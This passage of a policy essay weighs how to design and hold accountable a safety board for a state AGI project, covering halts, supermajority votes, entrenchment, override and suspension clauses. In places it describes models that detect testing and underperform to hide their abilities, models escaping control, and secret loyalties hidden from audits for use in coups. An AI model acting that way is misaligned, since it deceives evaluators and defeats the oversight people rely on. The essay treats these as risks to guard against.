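A foreign agent on the staff could use the same power for sabotage. One hour-long false alarm every working day would stop the project for about 250 hours a year, or just over ten days, though managers would become suspicious long before the year ended. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff request a halt but not order one, with another team quickly reviewing each request. That would make sabotage harder, but it could be too slow if a model can escape control within minutes. She prefers to let everyone stop the project and require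 senior approval for halts of more than an hour.

That approval should come from the project's risk monitoring team, whose pay and promotion should not depend on finishing the model. If the managers responsible for the training schedule can let a halt lapse, they will be tempted to let most halts lapse.

A supermajority rule involves a similar trade-off. Suppose five board members judge independently, and each has an 80% chance of approving a safe model and a 30% chance of approving a dangerous one.

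| Votes needed | Chance the board approves a safe model | Chance it approves a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 3% |

Requiring a fourth vote prevents about four-fifths of the approvals of dangerous models, but the board also rejects a quarter of the safe models instead of one in 17. A safe model would have only a 30% chance of passing each of four checkpoints at the first attempt.

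The real benefit would be smaller than these figures indicate, because all five members would read the same safety case and so wouldn't judge independently. Some models can tell when people are testing them and deliberately perform badly to hide what they can do. If a model deceives the evaluators this way, it will probably deceive all five members too, and a fourth vote would add little. The members' judgments would be more independent if two evaluation teams worked separately and each sent the board its own report.

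The other danger is stalemate. A board that refuses too often gives the president a good argument for abolishing it, especially if a halt has already lasted six months and a foreign rival is three months behind. Even people who support the rules may then agree to an exception. Halting a model that is already in use can also be risky. If hospitals or the armed forces depend on it to detect cyberattacks, the project needs a safe way to withdraw it. Before anyone comes to rely on the model, its safety case should include a plan for doing so.

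The law could reduce the pressure by allowing safety research and smaller training runs to continue during a halt. It could also give the board 60 days to decide. If the board missed that deadline, the question would go to Congress with the evaluators' reports, and the model would stay off unless both chambers voted to proceed. If missing the deadline led to automatic approval instead, a president would have a reason to keep the board's seats empty.

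## What do these devices cost in democratic accountability?

If a safety board refuses to approve a model, voters who disagree cannot directly remove the board's members. Every insulating device weakens voters' control to some degree, and more effective devices weaken it more.

### What voters lose

In 1789 James Madison told the House that officials should depend on the president and the president on the people. Alvis (2019), in *The Contested Removal Power*, argues that independent commissions break this "chain of dependence", so voters can't tell whom to hold responsible. The Supreme Court's majority reasoned similarly in *Slaughter*. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England who supports independent central banks, worries in *Unelected Power* (2018) about what happens after a failure. When an elected government fails, people can vote it out and still believe in the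 system. "But we cannot vote out our unelected governors," he writes in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* (The Regulatory Review), so people who are angry with them may lose faith in the system.

These devices also make mistakes last longer, because veto points make bad laws as hard to repeal as good ones. Congress settled on Yucca Mountain in 1987, and the law still permits a permanent nuclear waste repository nowhere else, although Congress has long refused to fund one there.

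Governments don't weigh protected budgets against other needs. Suppose a government spends $100 billion a year and has locked in $70 billion of it through trust funds and long contracts. If a recession forces it to save $10 billion, it has to cut the unprotected programs by a third instead of cutting everything by 10%, even if some of them are more useful than the protected ones.

Politicians sometimes want an insulated body because it will take the blame. The 2010 health law created a 15-member Independent Payment Advisory Board to slow spending growth in Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017), supporters of such bodies expected appointed members with long terms to make the "hard decisions". If the board had cut payments to hospitals, members of Congress could have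 blamed the board, which could have blamed the savings target that Congress had set years earlier.

### What voters gain

Voters also want governments to keep some promises. A worker who has paid payroll tax for forty years gains little from a Congress that is free to cancel pensions in any year. *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert 2019) describes the trade-off between stable law that people can rely on and the wishes of current majorities. But a majority may be worse off if it can't commit, as in the tax example, where the government ended up with neither the plant nor the revenue.

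Madison's chain of accountability, from officials to the president to voters, also gives voters only weak control. A voter gets one vote for president every four years to judge everything the government does, and a second-term president can't run again. Congress represents voters too, so an official who answers only to the president may be less accountable overall. In *A Test of Executive Power*, Galston defends independent agencies as a check on presidents and a source of informed judgment. He quotes Senator Daniel Webster's 1835 warning that an absolute power of dismissal turns public officers into "sycophants".

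The next government can't undo every decision. Tucker lists policy by trial and error among the values of democracy, but trial and error works only if people can correct the error. A new government can't recall a stolen or published model the way it can reverse a tax rise. A rule that delays an irreversible decision leaves later voters with more choices.

A halt can also take choices away from later voters, who couldn't undo a decisive lead that a foreign rival gained in the meantime. Irreversibility is therefore a much stronger reason for a short halt, while evaluators gather evidence, than for an indefinite one.

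### Forbidding repeal and making it expensive

American law lets a majority make its policies hard to repeal but doesn't let it forbid repeal. Vermeule and Posner think this distinction makes no sense. They imagine a legislature that bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds majority may lift the ban. A later simple majority might try to repeal the two-thirds rule first and then the ban. The drafters can block this by applying the two-thirds rule to itself, which lawyers call entrenchment.

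Suppose the legislature replaces a park's concrete paths with gravel instead of requiring a two-thirds vote to let cyclists in. A later majority wants to admit cyclists but isn't willing to pay for repaving. Cyclists stay out in both cases, yet courts would object only to the two-thirds rule. Vermeule and Posner reply that a legal obstacle is as real as a physical one.

They also argue that entrenchment can burden successors less than other ways of binding them. A government that wants to convince an adversary of its resolve could station troops abroad, knowing that its successors would suffer politically if they brought them home. Or it could pass a large military budget that only a two-thirds majority could cut. The successors might well prefer the budget rule. By the same logic, requiring a two-thirds vote to change an AI project's halting threshold might be better than signing contracts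 with heavy cancellation charges, because it would waste no money.

Their answer to the fear of a reckless temporary majority is less convincing. They rightly point out that such a majority could already abolish the military or give away the treasury, but that is a poor reason to give it another way to do lasting damage. A two-thirds rule is also harder to undo in an emergency than gravel. If the need for cyclists became urgent enough, a simple majority could pay to repave the paths, but under a two-thirds rule, 60 senators out of 100 would fail however good their reasons were. This matters for AI safety rules because a rule that seems prudent today could later block an urgent security fix.

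Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, reply that the Constitution forbids legislative entrenchment, which would in effect let Congress pass constitutional amendments by majority vote. As a matter of policy, they would generally accept entrenchment only if a measure had to win the same supermajority to pass as it would take to repeal it. Suppose 51 senators could pass a rule that took 67 votes to repeal. Then 34 senators could keep it alive long after most of its supporters had lost their seats. If the rule had needed 67 votes to begin with, it would at least have started with broad support, and the need to win over opponents would probably have improved it. (American treaties have the reverse problem, since it takes two-thirds of the Senate to approve one, but presidents leave them alone.)

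### Two supermajority rules that gave way

Congress tried to entrench the Medicare board. The board's proposals would take effect automatically unless Congress either passed a substitute that saved at least as much or ended the process altogether. The Senate would need 60 votes to waive the savings requirement. According to Grealy (2017), in *Examining Bipartisan Legislation to Improve the Medicare Program*, the law also gave Congress one quick way to end the process, a resolution that could not be amended or filibustered but had to be enacted by August 15, 2017.

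The special procedures did nothing to save the board and gave its critics one more complaint. Each chamber of Congress may set its own rules, so the House voted on the opening day of three successive Congresses, in 2013, 2015 and 2017, that the procedures would not apply to it. The quick exit turned out not to matter either. A resolution with 25 Republican sponsors died in a Senate committee (LegiScan's *US SJR17* (2017)), and Congress then abolished the board in an ordinary budget law in February 2018, before it had done any work (AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018)). No president had ever nominated a member, and the Congressional Research Service explained in 2017 that Medicare spending had not grown fast enough to trigger the board's duties.

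Britain had a similar experience with the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, which required two-thirds of all MPs to vote for an early election. Theresa May got the votes in 2017. Boris Johnson failed three times in 2019, so his government passed a short bill that set the act aside and named an election date. The bill needed only a simple majority, as the Institute for Government's *Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011* explains. Parliament repealed the act in 2022.

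Politicians who want to bind their successors usually have better methods than a supermajority rule. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) calls these methods functional entrenchment. For example, a coalition that wants strict climate rules to last could create tradeable pollution permits, and the companies that held the permits would then defend the system. In another example, Wisconsin's Republicans in 2011 weakened public-sector unions, which had helped Democrats win elections. Levinson and Sachs ask why courts condemn an unrepealable statute but ignore these methods, which can have the same effect, and find no fully persuasive answer.

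Hidden obstacles to changing a program may be worse for voters than open ones. Anyone can read a two-thirds rule and see who is using it to block a change, but it is much harder to see that a program survives because its managers placed contracts in 20 states. This is a reason to protect AI safety rules with obstacles written into the statute, even if hidden ones would last longer.

### Tucker's conditions

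Tucker accepts that some public bodies should be independent of both the president and Congress, but only under strict conditions. Expertise isn't enough, because experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians. The best reason for independence is that politicians will be tempted to break a promise that most of the public wants them to keep. That temptation exists in much of government, so he adds further conditions to avoid justifying independence for nearly everything. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints the conditions in full. An AI safety board does much worse on the main ones than a central bank.

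| Condition | Central bank setting interest rates | Board reviewing a secret AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Elected politicians set a goal that outsiders can monitor | Largely met, since anyone can look up inflation | Not met, since nobody can count the disasters it prevented |
| The public's preferences are fairly settled | Met, since few people want high inflation | Partly met: people want to avoid disaster but disagree about what to give up |
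| Politicians will be tempted to break the promise | Met | Met |
| The tools work, and outside experts can judge them | Mostly met | Weak, since tests can miss dangers and secrecy excludes most experts |
| The body makes no big choices about values or about who gains and loses | Roughly met in normal times | Not met if the board decides how much risk is acceptable |
| The legislature can oversee the body | Met | Possible only for people with access to secrets |

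Tucker also has rules for how the body should work. Its members should have equal votes and long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to fill it with allies. It should publish how it plans to use its discretion. Its powers should restrict people's freedom no more than the goal requires. Legislators should be able to judge separately whether the body is doing its job and whether the law that created it still makes sense.

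The values problem is hard to avoid. Suppose the board can hold a model back for a year of testing, at a cost to the country of $20 billion. A dangerous model would do $5 trillion of damage, and the tests would catch 80% of dangerous models. The delay is worth its cost if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 0.5%, because 0.5% × 80% × $5 trillion is $20 billion. One member may put the chance at 0.2% and another at 2%, and there are no past cases to settle the disagreement. A member who gives more weight to deaths than to lost income will also want to delay at a chance below 0.5%. If Congress doesn't say how much risk it will accept, the board's members will decide for everyone.

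Even if Congress does say how much risk is acceptable, it will struggle to check whether the board obeyed. A board that tolerated a 1% risk of disaster every year would have about a 90% chance of getting through its first decade without one, compared with 99.9% for a board that tolerated only 0.01%. If neither had a disaster in that time, their safety records would look the same to Congress.

Tucker sees a similar weakness in bank supervision. Supervisors insist that they can't publish what they know about a bank's condition, so legislators can't judge their work until a bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it inconsistent with democratic values. He wants politicians to approve how much stress the financial system should be able to withstand. According to Money and Banking, he suggests expressing this as a number, such as a limit on the expected frequency of severe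 crises. For AI, the board's work would be hard to check even with such a number, and waiting for a failure would be a much worse way to judge it than in banking.

Minor failures are easier to count than major ones. The law could require the board to predict how often the project's models will get past a restriction or hide something from their testers, and then to report how often they did. A board that was regularly surprised by minor failures would probably be wrong about major ones too.

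By Tucker's standards, a body that can't meet the conditions should stay under political control. But the temptation to break the promise is at least as strong for AI as for inflation, so leaving everything to the president is also unattractive. A reasonable compromise is to have Congress set the acceptable risk, limit the board to deciding whether the evidence meets that standard, and let elected politicians overrule the board in public. Without something like this, the board may not survive its first serious mistake. The economist Luigi Zingales, defending Tucker, points out that experts inevitably make mistakes, and that they then lose legitimacy unless elected politicians have given them a goal that others can monitor.

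### A project that serves its own leaders

An insulated pension office can waste money but can't take over the country, whereas an insulated AGI project might be able to, or might help a president do it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research nonprofit Forethought.

People who try to seize power have always needed helpers, and helpers can refuse. In August 1991 the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson and his co-authors argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leaders. The people who build a model could give it a secret loyalty that it would hide during tests and keep once the armed forces began to use it. Or a few officials could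 keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and break into computers better than their opponents could.

A single state project would make such exclusive access more likely, because there might be no other American developer with a comparable model. Some insulating devices would add to the danger. Permanent funding would let the project's leaders continue without asking Congress for more money, fixed terms would make them harder to dismiss, and secrecy would hide what they were doing.

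The paper proposes safeguards meant to spread control. Projects should have firm rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several groups so that no one has exclusive access. Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

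These ideas are sensible but hard to carry out. An audit may not find a well-hidden loyalty in a model. If Congress and the courts had access to a model as capable as the president's, they could use it to check the administration's claims, but every extra copy would give thieves another chance to steal it. A model can refuse to help with a coup only if it recognises one, which could be difficult after a disputed election when both sides claim to have won.

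The American founders had a similar worry about armies, which they both needed and feared. The Constitution lets Congress fund most programs for as long as it likes, but prohibits army appropriations that last more than two years. Since 1689, Britain's Parliament has had to keep renewing the law that governs its armed forces, and it now does so every five years. Both countries gave the most dangerous part of the government less financial or legal insulation than the rest, and their armed forces have still lasted for centuries.

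### Rules that go out of date

AI safety rules can become obsolete faster than almost any other kind of law. Suppose Congress requires tests for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and better methods then halve the computing needed for a given ability every eight months. After two years, a developer could build an equally capable model with an eighth as many operations and wouldn't have to test it. If Congress had made the rule hard to change, a later Congress would struggle to lower the outdated threshold.

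Rules can also become too strict. A test that made sense when only one project had a certain ability may be pointless once freely available models have it too. The project would lose time to a test that made nobody safer, and its leaders would have a fair complaint to use against the useful rules.

### Ways to keep both protection and control

Several arrangements let elected politicians change a safety rule but stop them from dropping it quietly. They differ in who can make the change, how quickly, and how much of it the public would see.

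| Arrangement | Who can change the rule | How fast | How visibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause: the rule expires on a set date | Congress, or any part of it able to block renewal | On the expiry date | Poorly, since nobody has to vote against the rule |
| Review clause: experts must reassess the rule on a set date | Congress, or an evaluator whom it has authorised | Months, or weeks if the evaluator decides | Well, if they publish the review |
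| Override by a public vote | Both chambers with the president, or two-thirds of each without him | Days, if the law limits debate | Very well, since each member's vote is on record |
| Suspension with published reasons | The president | At once | Fairly well, though the key facts may be secret |
| Cleared congressional staff and inspectors general | Nobody; they can only investigate and report | They could raise an alarm within days | At first, only to members of Congress |

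Sunset clauses look democratic because they make every new Congress decide again whether to keep a law. Vermeule and Posner call them the mirror image of entrenchment, since a later majority can't keep the law by doing nothing. In March 2020 the FBI's expanded power to demand business records lapsed because Congress hadn't completed a renewal. Civil liberties groups welcomed the lapse, but a halting rule could disappear in the same way. It is safer to put an expiry date on the project's authority to train models than on its safety rules.

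**Review clauses** are better suited to details that age quickly, such as the list of tests or the computing threshold. Congress could order a review every six months and keep the old threshold in force until a new one replaced it, so that a late review wouldn't leave a gap. An evaluator with the power to update the rule could also weaken it, so Congress could reserve any loosening for itself.

**An override** lets politicians overrule the board, but only in public. The closing of surplus military bases worked similarly. An independent commission drew up a list, and if the president accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the whole list. Congress let all five lists between 1988 and 2005 take effect. Most members agreed that some bases had to close, and the procedure stopped each of them from saving a base at home. An AI override would need the opposite default, with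 the model staying off until Congress voted to use it.

Congress can't let one chamber override a halt alone, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such decisions must pass both chambers and go to the president. The president could therefore sign an override to get the model or veto it to preserve the halt. Congress could also make each override temporary. In Canada, a legislature may set aside certain constitutional rights by saying so expressly in a law, but the declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. A limit of 90 days would suit an AI model better.

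**Suspension** is faster, and an emergency may leave no time for a vote. Britain's Bank of England Act 1998 is a good model. It lets the Treasury take over interest-rate decisions in extreme economic circumstances. The Treasury must put its order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it, and after three months in any case. No government has used this power, perhaps partly because it would have to explain itself publicly. Tucker similarly wants any override power to be explicit in the statute and visible to the legislature and the public. *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of his book in The American Interest, notes that politicians who think an agency is failing should also have to say so openly.

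But if a president suspended a safety rule and connected an AI model to military networks the same afternoon, a vote against the suspension 28 days later might come too late. So how soon a suspension takes effect should depend on whether the project can undo the step it allows. The president might be allowed to continue a training run at an isolated site as soon as the reasons were published, because the project could still delete the model. Releasing the model, or copying it to other sites, would have to wait for a vote in Congress.

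**Cleared staff and inspectors general** can't change any rule, but without them Congress wouldn't know what it was voting on. Members of Congress can see secrets without a security clearance, but their staff need one, and few members could assess a long technical safety case alone. A small permanent team of cleared engineers working for the relevant committees would help. But the executive branch has a large say in who gets a clearance, so it could slow the team down.

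Inspectors general are easier to remove than the law suggests. Since 2022 a president has had to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing one. Donald Trump gave neither before his mass dismissals of January 2025. That September Judge Ana Reyes found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone, because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. A stronger arrangement would stop the project from spending money on training whenever it refused to give Congress's own staff access. The staff would then have some leverage even if there were no inspector general.

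Secrecy still limits what voters can learn. Members voting on an override might have to rely on evidence they couldn't discuss in public. The board could publish a short statement of which standard the model had failed and how serious it considered the failure, while keeping the test methods secret. Voters couldn't check the board's reasoning, but they would know that it had objected and how their senators had voted.
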